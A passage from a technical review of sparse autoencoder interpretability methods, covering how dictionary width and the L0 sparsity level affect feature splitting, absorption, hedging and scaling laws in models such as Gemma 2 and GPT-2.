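This metric doesn't transfer easily to models of other sizes. Chanin and colleagues chose its cut-offs by inspecting their own data, and the metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaces the switching-off step with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This version also works in late layers, so it is better suited to comparing models at the same relative depth.

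### Sorting a wide dictionary into new and reworked latents

The first-letter task covers 26 features that the researchers chose in advance. To learn what else a wider dictionary contains, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one. They applied it to eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 (the model's hidden size) to 98,304, which is 128 times the hidden size.

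For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the most similar direction in the narrower one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They call the latent novel if the similarity is below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding a novel latent to the narrower SAE usually improves its reconstruction, so the latent must carry information that was missing. Adding a reconstruction latent usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counts the same information twice. They therefore group reconstruction latents with their counterparts in the narrower SAE and swap whole groups.

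In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 latents (43%) had no close match in an SAE with 768. Two SAEs of the same width had matches for 94% of their latents, so most of the 43% comes from the change in width. One of the unmatched latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the narrower SAE have similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched latents (those with a similarity of 0.7 or less) to the narrower SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error was 18% lower than the narrower one's, so latents that the narrower SAE lacked account for roughly half of the improvement.

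Reworking appears to account for the rest. Swapping groups of reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, so the wider SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. The effect on error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report in their main results that swaps lowered error on average, but note in an appendix that swaps generally raised it. Both can be true if a few swaps lowered it a lot. Some swapped latents each closely resembled several latents in the narrow SAE, which splitting alone would not produce.

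Stitching also gave a smooth transition from the narrow SAE to the wide one with the 16K and 32K Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. However, the similarity cut-off that best separated novel latents from reworked ones was 0.4 for this model. Applying a cut-off of 0.7 to both models would overstate the share of novel latents in Gemma. The cause of the change is unclear, because the two models differ in hidden size and their SAEs differ in training method. Even so, a study of several model sizes would have to find the right cut-off for each model.

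Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE to test whether latents in wide SAEs are combinations. A meta-SAE is trained on another SAE's latent directions instead of a language model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the Android latent into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

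Given descriptions of the parts of one latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar width made its reconstruction only slightly worse.

This is reasonable evidence that directions in a wide SAE share components with those in a narrow one, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is only a combination. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also had to rebuild 49,152 directions from 2,304 parts, so it could succeed only by finding parts that many directions share, even if the model also has a separate Einstein feature.

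### Whether common features survive as the dictionary widens

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of basic features. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list may still exist, and that wider SAEs recover more of it. Under what they call the recovery principle, an SAE too narrow to hold every feature still finds the most common ones, and a wider SAE keeps these and adds less common ones.

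They derive it as a theorem. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for every feature outside the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the width or on the total number of features. Widening the SAE shrinks $T(m)$, so more features pass. The proof makes four main assumptions:

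- Each activation is exactly the sum of $K$ feature directions, and the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be worked out from the sum.
- The SAE may use the same number $K$ of latents per input, and training brings its error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
- No feature always comes with another. For any two features, the first appears without the second at least some minimum share of the time.
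- Strengths vary freely, so that no two features keep a fixed ratio.

The third assumption fails for general and specific features, since every text about cats is also about pets. Another theorem covers families of one general feature and two specific ones, where exactly one of the specific features is present whenever the general one is. If such a family is common enough, a wide SAE has a latent for each of the three features, with the same firing pattern as that feature. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every feature had a strength of 1, so the fourth assumption failed and absorption did not worsen reconstruction.

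Researchers can't use the theorem to work out how wide an SAE has to be. If feature frequencies follow a power law, with the $i$-th most common feature's frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the width. Making an SAE 32 times wider would therefore guarantee only 5.7 times as many features. The constant in the proof also grows at least as fast as $K^{K/2}$, which is about $10^{24}$ for $K = 32$, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for undersized dictionaries of practical size. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations than the theorem guarantees, and the evidence for the principle comes from experiments.

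Researchers trained TopK SAEs with nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million texts for two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the openly available llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each SAE, they counted the latents that had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider SAE for the same model.

| Width | $k$ | Wider SAEs to match | Matched in all of them, Gemini | Matched in all of them, Nemotron |
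|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The main result, that about 70% of latents persist, is for a width of 4,096, the best of the three in the table. When the researchers compared the latents' activations instead of their directions, the figures at that width were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Gemini's figure at a width of 32,768 was only 48.5%, but most of the shortfall has little to do with width, because a second SAE of the same width, trained from a different random start, matched only 54.5%.

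More common latents were more likely to persist. In a Gemini SAE with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time. For Nemotron, the figure was between 82% and 92%. This fits the recovery principle, though the association was weaker at the smallest widths.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether general latents come back after splitting. They looked for latents that identify the first letter or first two letters of a word, the country or continent of a city, and the biological group of a species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average F1 of the best single latent peaked at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. The table follows one example, the letter "a" in the Gemini SAEs, as width increases. It gives the share of words with each beginning on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired.

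| Width | $k$ | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, specific latents for ab-, ap- and as- fired in place of the general latent on most of its words. Their directions had a substantial component along the general "a" direction, as latent B's does in the worked example. In the widest SAE, the general latent again fired on almost all the words, though there were still specific latents.

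But $k$ also increased along with width, from 32 to 128. When the researchers gave the narrower SAEs a $k$ of 128 as well, the general latent no longer disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too tightly. They checked this at five widths, which did not include 2,048. The choice of $k$ affected the persistence results less. At a width of 4,096, a $k$ of 128 lowered the figures to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

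These findings are easier to reconcile with the stitching results than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, width grew by a factor of 128 while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. Combined latents should appear under these conditions, on Peng and colleagues' account, because the SAEs gained many latents but could activate hardly any more of them at once. Both papers also find that wider SAEs keep many of the narrower ones' features and add others.

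Gemma Scope 2 is closer to the GPT-2 case because its L0 targets don't rise with width, so a user can't assume that a general latent will reappear in the million-latent dictionaries.

These experiments also used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. The suites that a comparison across model sizes would use instead decompose one activation per token at intermediate layers, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a natural next test. Their two models also come from different developers, so the results don't show whether persistence changes with size within one family.

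### Matryoshka training

If splitting and absorption arise because a wide SAE can do without its general latents, one remedy is to train it so that it can't. Matryoshka SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, work this way. The developer picks several lengths for the first part of the dictionary, $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, with $m_n$ equal to the full width, and adds up the reconstruction errors at each length:

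$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m_i} \right\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity term}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone, and the sparsity term depends on the design.

Suppose that latent A in the "short" example is in the shortest part of the list and latent B is not. On the word "short", the shortest part has to reconstruct (1, 1) without B. Its squared error is 1 if A fires and 2 if A stays silent, as absorption requires. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now increases the error in the shortest part every time "short" occurs. Whether A keeps firing depends on how these two effects balance.

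*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on artificial features arranged in a tree, where a specific feature can occur only if the more general one above it does. An ordinary SAE with one latent per feature showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same width recovered the true features.

The evidence from language models is narrower. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in the *SAEBench* results for Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. Their scores on several practical tasks also improved or stayed level as the dictionary widened. The same paper warns that Matryoshka training does not fully solve these problems, but this claim also helps justify the further method it proposes. These results come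 from one 2-billion-parameter model, so the improvement may be larger or smaller in a model ten times the size.

The usual measure of composition could make the benefit appear to change with model size. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes this measure as the average cosine similarity between each latent and its most similar neighbour in the dictionary. Random directions are closer together in fewer dimensions. With 16,384 random directions, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour would be about 0.16 at the hidden size of Gemma 3 270M and about 0.05 at that of Gemma 3 27B. A study that compares composition scores across model sizes should first subtract this kind of random baseline.

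In Gemma Scope 2, Matryoshka training should make the general latents more reliable than those in the first Gemma Scope. It also lets a researcher use the first part of a dictionary as a narrower dictionary from the same training run. But it doesn't add room for features that didn't fit in the full dictionary.

### Which questions tolerate a difference in width

A researcher can usually check whether two models both represent a common feature, such as French text, even if their dictionaries differ in width, because common features appear in small dictionaries and many remain in larger ones. The search should allow several latents per feature, so that a feature split across latents isn't mistaken for a missing one.

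Finding a feature in both models' dictionaries is fairly reliable evidence that both models represent it. If the feature is missing from one dictionary, that model may still represent it, because the dictionary may be too narrow or more specific latents may have absorbed the feature. A linear probe trained on the model's own activations can help distinguish these cases from a real absence. If the probe detects a feature that is missing from the dictionary, the problem is with the dictionary.

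How common a feature must be for an SAE to find it depends on the model as well as the width. Under the recovery principle, a feature has to stand out against $T(m)$, the total frequency of everything the SAE has no room for. If a larger model represents more rare features, its $T(m)$ is higher at the same width. Its SAE could then miss a moderately common feature that the smaller model's SAE finds, even though both models have it.

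Counts and shares are much more sensitive to the choice of width, because the proportions of new, split and combined latents in the total change with width and vary by subject.

Average specificity depends partly on dictionary width, because at the same L0 the average latent fires less often in a wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues found that wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as narrow ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. A wider dictionary could therefore make a larger model's features look more specialised even when its broad features are unchanged. It is safer to pick a particular feature, such as "starts with a", and compare how broadly its latents fire in each model.

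Even then, looking at one latent at one width can mislead. If the Gemini SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents had come from a small model and a large one, a researcher might have reported that general letter features break down as models get larger.

No single width suits every purpose. When Leask and colleagues tested how well single latents from their GPT-2 SAEs could classify text, the effect of width differed across eight datasets. Removing a concept without disturbing others tended to work less well with wider dictionaries, though not every increase in width made it worse. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. But the best width for a small model may not be the best for a large one, so tuning the width on one model and reusing it on the other favours the model used for tuning.

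## Choosing the sparsity level: what a wrong L0 does

Some apparent effects of width may come from sparsity. In the letter-feature experiments, general latents stopped disappearing when Peng and colleagues let the narrower SAEs activate more latents per text.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 determines which directions an SAE learns, and that a wrong value makes it learn the wrong ones. Papers that introduce SAE designs, by contrast, usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat every point on the curve as a legitimate compromise, with a lower L0 giving a less accurate but shorter description of each token.

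### Why too low an L0 mixes features

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, whose directions are at right angles, and each has a strength of 1 when present. Of every 100 tokens, 10 have only A, 10 have only B, 60 have both and 20 have neither, so the average token has 1.4 features. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one per token. The table compares the correct dictionary, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one in which latent A's direction has tilted to (0.8, 0.6).

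| Features on the token | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| B only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.06 |

When both features are present, the correct dictionary has to leave one out, while the tilted latent reconstructs most of both. Tilting cuts the average error by 90%, so training favours the tilted dictionary even though latent A no longer represents A alone. If the SAE could activate two latents, the correct dictionary would have no error, so tilting could not reduce it.

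Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The tokens that matter are those in a set $S$, where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but the limit on active latents excludes latent $j$. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, then

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2\,\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(S)\,\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid S\,]$$

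On all other tokens, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. A slight tilt always lowers the total error, so training that starts from the correct dictionary moves away from it.

They also tested this on artificial data with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, for an average of two per input. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They initialized a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it limits only the average number of active latents. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature, but none of each other. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative amount of the first feature. In a language model,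 a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative Harry Potter component just because the two subjects rarely occur together.

The mixing vanished when the features were uncorrelated. The proof does not predict this, since its formula is negative whenever two features ever compete for a place. The discrepancy probably arises because the SAE in the proof has no offsets. In an ordinary SAE, the decoder offset can supply the average amount of a feature that the limit excludes, so tilting a latent helps only if that feature is unusually common or unusually rare when the latent fires. Mixing is still a concern in language models, because most features of a text are correlated with many others.

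A larger test used 50 features with random correlations between them and an average of 11 active per input. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Too low an L0 was also harder to correct during training than too high an L0. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 recovered the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

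These results undermine the usual practice of ranking SAEs by plotting error against L0. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The plot would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the mixed one.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions $w_i$ and $w_j$:

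$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain some of the same extra feature, their directions become more similar. For example, two latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared direction, and are otherwise at right angles, have a similarity of 0.09. On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0, and this remained roughly true when 50 features shared 40 dimensions.

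For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0, on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier performs on more than 100 tasks using only a few latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked near the same point. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK but nearer 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

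The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing is the best evidence that an L0 of 200 is meaningful, because probing does not depend on the angles between latents. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial data. At layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range above 200, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. A wrong L0 also appears to do less damage than in the artificial data. Their F1 scores for layer 12 range from about 0.78 to 0.84, so a badly chosen L0 lowered F1 by a few hundredths on this test.

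Even one SAE may have no single right L0. At layer 12, the researchers measured how strongly each latent's direction lines up with ordinary activations. If each latent represents one feature, most of these values should be close to zero. They were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and tightly clustered at 200. At 750 the cluster was tighter still, but a second group of very large values appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This may be why JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, kept much better probing scores than BatchTopK at high L0.

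Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. The highest target L0 is 150 in Gemma Scope 2 and 100 in *Qwen-Scope*. If the right L0 for these models is also about 200, every SAE in both suites mixes features to some extent. This is less certain for Gemma Scope 2 because it uses Matryoshka training, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test.

Latents that mix features distort a comparison across model sizes more when they occur in only one of the models. Suppose the right L0 were 100 for a small model and 300 for a large one, and a researcher used 100 for both. Each of the larger model's latents would respond to several related subjects. Steering adds a latent's direction to the activation to change what the model writes, so it would push several features at once and work less predictably. The researcher might conclude that larger models have less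 interpretable features, when the only cause was the dictionary's low L0.

### Narrow dictionaries have a lower best L0

A dictionary too narrow to hold every feature produces a similar kind of mixing, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in a 2025 paper. Suppose the SAE in the two-feature example has only one latent. If the latent points exactly at A, the average squared error is 0.70, because the SAE misses B entirely. Tilting the latent to (0.8, 0.6) lowers the error to 0.12. Raising the limit on active latents can't help, because there is no second latent to activate.

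In hedging, a latent picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, whereas in absorption both features have latents. A dictionary of any realistic width probably has both problems, with hedging involving the features it has no room for.

To see how width and L0 interact, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features. They reasoned that it should learn the 25 most common features, which averaged 7.6 active per input, compared with 11 for all 50. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest there, though some hedging remained. This suggests a simple rule for an SAE with $M$ latents:

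$$L_0^{\text{best}}(M) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the $i$-th most common feature. Halving the width reduced the best L0 by only 31%, because common features contribute most of the sum.

Peng and colleagues provide a test on real models, though they used embedding models and a different measure. In their main experiment, $k$ rose with width, so as a control they retrained three of the narrower SAEs for each model at $k = 128$ and left the wider SAEs unchanged. They then recounted the latents that persisted, meaning those with a match in every wider SAE. The last two columns show how many latents matched between two SAEs of the same width that differed either in $k$ or only in their random start.

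| Model | Width | Original $k$ | Persistent, original $k$ | Persistent, $k = 128$ | Matched after changing $k$ | Matched after changing random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 50.3% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 32 | 50.6% | 41.0% | 80.1% | – |
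| Nemotron | 4,096 | 32 | 69.4% | 63.6% | 80.2% | – |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 64 | 38.9% | 41.5% | 55.5% | – |

Gemini's drop from 72.6% to 58.7% at a width of 4,096 isn't explained by chance, because a second SAE at $k = 32$ with a different random start scored 72.7%. Nemotron's drop was smaller, and at a width of 32,768 its persistence rose slightly. Peng and colleagues say the results support the common practice of raising $k$ along with width. The artificial data also support this practice.

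The last two columns show roughly how much the dictionary itself depends on $k$. At a width of 4,096, changing $k$ left 28% of Gemini's latents without a match, about twice as many as changing the random start did. At 32,768, where $k$ only doubled, changing $k$ made little more difference than changing the random start.

The best $k$ in narrow SAEs is low when judged by persistence but high when judged by the letter features. Reconstruction error and delta loss usually keep improving as L0 rises, so they can't be used to identify a best value. Researchers who tune L0 should therefore choose a test close to their research question and use it for every model size.

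### Equal penalties do not give equal L0

In the basic JumpReLU design, activating a latent with strength $s$ and a direction at right angles to the others reduces the squared error by $s^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. Training therefore favours activating it only when $s^2 > \lambda$.

Suppose each token has 50 equally strong features in a small model and 200 in a large one, and the experimenter rescales both models' activations to an average squared length of 1. Each feature then contributes 0.02 in the small model and 0.005 in the large one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the SAE for the small model would activate all 50 latents and the SAE for the large model would activate none. Real features vary in strength, so the large model's L0 would fall, but not to zero. It would still be lower than the small model's, even though the large model has more features per token.

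Leaving out the rescaling doesn't solve the problem. If the larger model's activations are twice as long, $s^2$ is four times as large for a feature that makes up the same share of the activation. The same $\lambda$ then leaves more latents active in the larger model, even if it has no more features.

There is still one argument for fixing $\lambda$, though it probably doesn't hold for language models. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on their 50 artificial features, using a recipe from Anthropic, a wide range of penalties gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. Below 11, each extra active latent removes a lot of error, and above 11 an extra latent has nothing left to represent. If language models had such a clear boundary, one $\lambda$ could let each model settle at its own best L0, which using the same $k$ for every model would prevent. But a real model's features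 probably fade gradually from strong to weak, in which case L0 would change with the penalty.

TopK, BatchTopK and penalties with a target L0 avoid this accidental variation, but the same L0 may not suit both models equally well.

### Whether larger models need a higher L0

The main argument for using a higher L0 on larger models is that they probably represent more features, and some of the additional ones will be present on a typical token. Larger models can also have more features active at once for the same amount of interference, because the typical overlap between two random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden size.

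Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had too low an L0. They think the neighbouring latents for San Francisco landmarks all contain a shared San Francisco feature. In their own Gemini SAEs, latents for different two-letter beginnings such as "ab-" and "ap-" were similar in the same way at a width of 32,768, with a median cosine similarity of 0.144. At a width of 131,072 it was 0.008, but $k$ had also doubled, so either change could explain the drop. Even if they are right about Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller Claude model might have needed the same L0.

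The number of features present on a token depends on the text as well as the model, and rare features add little to the average. If a larger model has 180,000 features that a smaller one lacks, and each occurs on one token in 100,000, they add only 1.8 features to the average token. If it instead has 500 additional features that each occur on one token in 20, they add 25. The best L0 therefore depends on whether larger models gain common features or mainly rare ones.

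The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. If the rule from the artificial data holds, features that don't fit in the dictionary don't count towards its best L0. Two models whose dictionaries have 16,384 latents each could then need a similar L0 even if one model has ten times as many features, provided their most common features occur about equally often. Equal expansion factors would give the larger model a wider dictionary, so its best L0 should be somewhat higher.

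The measurements by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't show how the best L0 changes with model size. Both of their models had a best L0 of around 200, but Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have similar hidden sizes (2,304 and 2,048) and come from different families. The result doesn't support any fixed rule, such as raising L0 in proportion to hidden size or keeping it constant. Repeating the sweep on Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B would be a much better test.

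### A procedure for each model size

Until someone establishes a general rule, the safest course is to find a workable range of L0 separately for each model:

1. Choose the widths and a layer at the same relative depth in each model, since the best L0 depends on width and may depend on the layer.
2. Train a series of SAEs on each model with L0 doubling each time, for example 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million tokens per SAE in their first sweeps, so six would need 3 billion, less than one 16K SAE in Gemma Scope. If L0 changes during training, it should start high and come down.
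3. Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 for each model and find where it starts to rise sharply as L0 falls. Discard the values below that point.
4. Run the same probing tasks on the remaining SAEs, and on the full activations of each model. Dividing the SAE's score by the full-activation score keeps a larger model's general advantage from influencing the choice.
5. If the good ranges overlap, use an L0 from the overlap for both models. If they don't, use each model's own best value, and also report the result at a common L0.

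If two L0 values both fit the evidence, the higher one is usually safer, because in the artificial data an L0 above the true value did less damage than one below it. This applies more to JumpReLU than to BatchTopK.

Only the shape of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve is comparable between models, because its level depends on hidden size, as does the level of the composition measure. Random directions would give a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.032 for Gemma 3 270M and 0.011 for Gemma 3 27B.

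Users of a published suite can apply steps 3 to 5 to the L0s it includes. For example, if probing scores in Gemma Scope 2 level off by an L0 of 100 for the 270M model but are still rising at 150 for the 27B model, the suite's L0 range is probably too low for the 27B model, which may account for a difference between the two models' latents.

L0 may also be too low if general latents have gaps in where they fire that close when L0 rises, or if many unrelated latents share a component of one common feature. It may be too high if probing scores fall or if a group of latents aligns strongly with a large share of ordinary activations. If doubling L0 changes the set of latents much more than retraining with a new random seed does, conclusions drawn at either value may not hold at the other.

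Some mixing will remain at any L0. An ordinary encoder scores each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when features overlap, no such score can in general give the exact probability that a feature is present. Evidence for one feature should count against another that would explain the same activation, and a single sum can't account for this. The paper's alternative, BeFOND, estimates all the latents together over several steps.

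At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of a subject without disturbing others. A BatchTopK SAE with the same training budget scored 0.748. So if $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing results both look good but the latents still seem mixed, the encoder, the training method or a narrow dictionary is a more likely cause than L0.

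## Estimating how much more dictionary a larger model needs

The best L0 depends on the dictionary's width, so a researcher comparing two models has to choose the width first. The larger model probably needs more latents. The main tool for estimating how many more is scaling laws, equations that predict an SAE's reconstruction error from its width and sparsity.

### A scaling law for one model

Gao and colleagues fitted the law that later work builds on. They trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, and ran each one until its error had almost stopped falling. For a width of $M$ and $k$ active latents, the error (measured as FVU) was close to

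$$L(M,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_M \log M + \gamma \log k \log M) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \log k)$$

with $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_M = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$.

The first exponential is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary widens:

- $\alpha$ sets its overall level.
- $\beta_M$ and $\gamma$ together set how fast it falls with width. Because $\gamma$ is negative, extra width helps more when more latents can be active.
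- $\beta_k$ is positive, which seems to mean that a higher $k$ makes the error worse. But the $\gamma$ term outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents.

The second exponential is the floor, or irreducible error. It doesn't contain $M$, so extra width doesn't reduce it, but it falls slowly as $k$ rises.

At $k = 32$ the law simplifies to

$$L(M, 32) \approx 1.49\,M^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

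The power of $M$, 0.163 here, is the width exponent. The table gives the predicted errors.

| Width | Error at $k = 32$ | Error at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Error falls slowly as the dictionary gets wider. At $k = 32$, halving the reducible part of the error takes about 71 times as many latents. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in the narrowest dictionary lowers the error about as much as making that dictionary six times wider.

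The law holds only when $k$ is much smaller than the hidden size, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the hidden size. Gao and colleagues also warn against treating a lower error in a wider dictionary as proof of better latents. The error is lower partly because a wider SAE can pass on more information. Picking one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits and picking one out of 16,384 takes 14, so with 32 active latents the wider SAE can pass on about 96 more bits per token.

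### What changes in a larger model

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. They also had worse width exponents, meaning error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened.

The worse exponents matter more for choosing a width, because they mean that no single width multiplier works at every dictionary size. Suppose a small model follows the $k = 32$ law above, and a larger model differs from it in just one respect, by an amount invented for illustration. The table shows how many times wider the larger model's dictionary would have to be to match the small model's error.

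| Difference in the larger model | To match 16,384 latents | To match 131,072 | To match 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible error 10% higher | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Width exponent 0.150 instead of 0.163 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Floor 0.05 higher | 3.0 | 4.9 | 10.6 |

Only the first difference gives a constant ratio. If the larger model has a worse exponent or a higher floor, the ratio grows as the small model's dictionary gets wider, so no single expansion factor gives both models the same error at every width. If the floor is higher, the larger model can't match the small model's lowest errors at any width.

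Gao and colleagues show the model-size result as a set of curves, without giving the models' sizes or an equation, so a researcher can't use it to work out how many latents to add when moving from, say, a 2-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one. In their short account of the result, they also don't say whether the fits allowed for a floor.

Holding $k$ at 32 could also explain part of the result. In the GPT-4 law, the width exponent is 0.16 at $k = 32$ and 0.22 at $k = 128$, so extra width helps less when $k$ is smaller. If a larger model has more features present on each token, a $k$ of 32 is a tighter limit for it, which would lower its exponent.

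Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on an open family of models while controlling width, sparsity and training. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares three ready-made SAEs, for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and finds the opposite trend, with lower error in the larger models. The paper attributes this to sparsity, since the share of latents active in the Gemma SAE was more than 100 times that in the Pythia SAE. The three models also come from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

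The GPT-4 constants shouldn't be used for other models either. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) refits the law to TopK SAEs with 16K, 32K and 65K latents, adding two terms for reconstruction from only the first part of the dictionary. Those terms change what the width constants mean but don't affect the meaning of the floor. The fitted floor at $k = 32$ is about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4.

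### Width exponents in Gemma 2

The largest set of measurements on open models covers two model sizes. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They mainly studied why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, but their fits also allow a rough comparison of the two models.

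They fitted a version of the GPT-4 law without the floor to each layer separately and read off its width exponent at an L0 of 50. They had to leave out the floor because most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which can't show whether a floor exists. Suppose that the error is 0.48 at 16,384 latents and 0.42 at 65,536. All three of these curves fit both points exactly:

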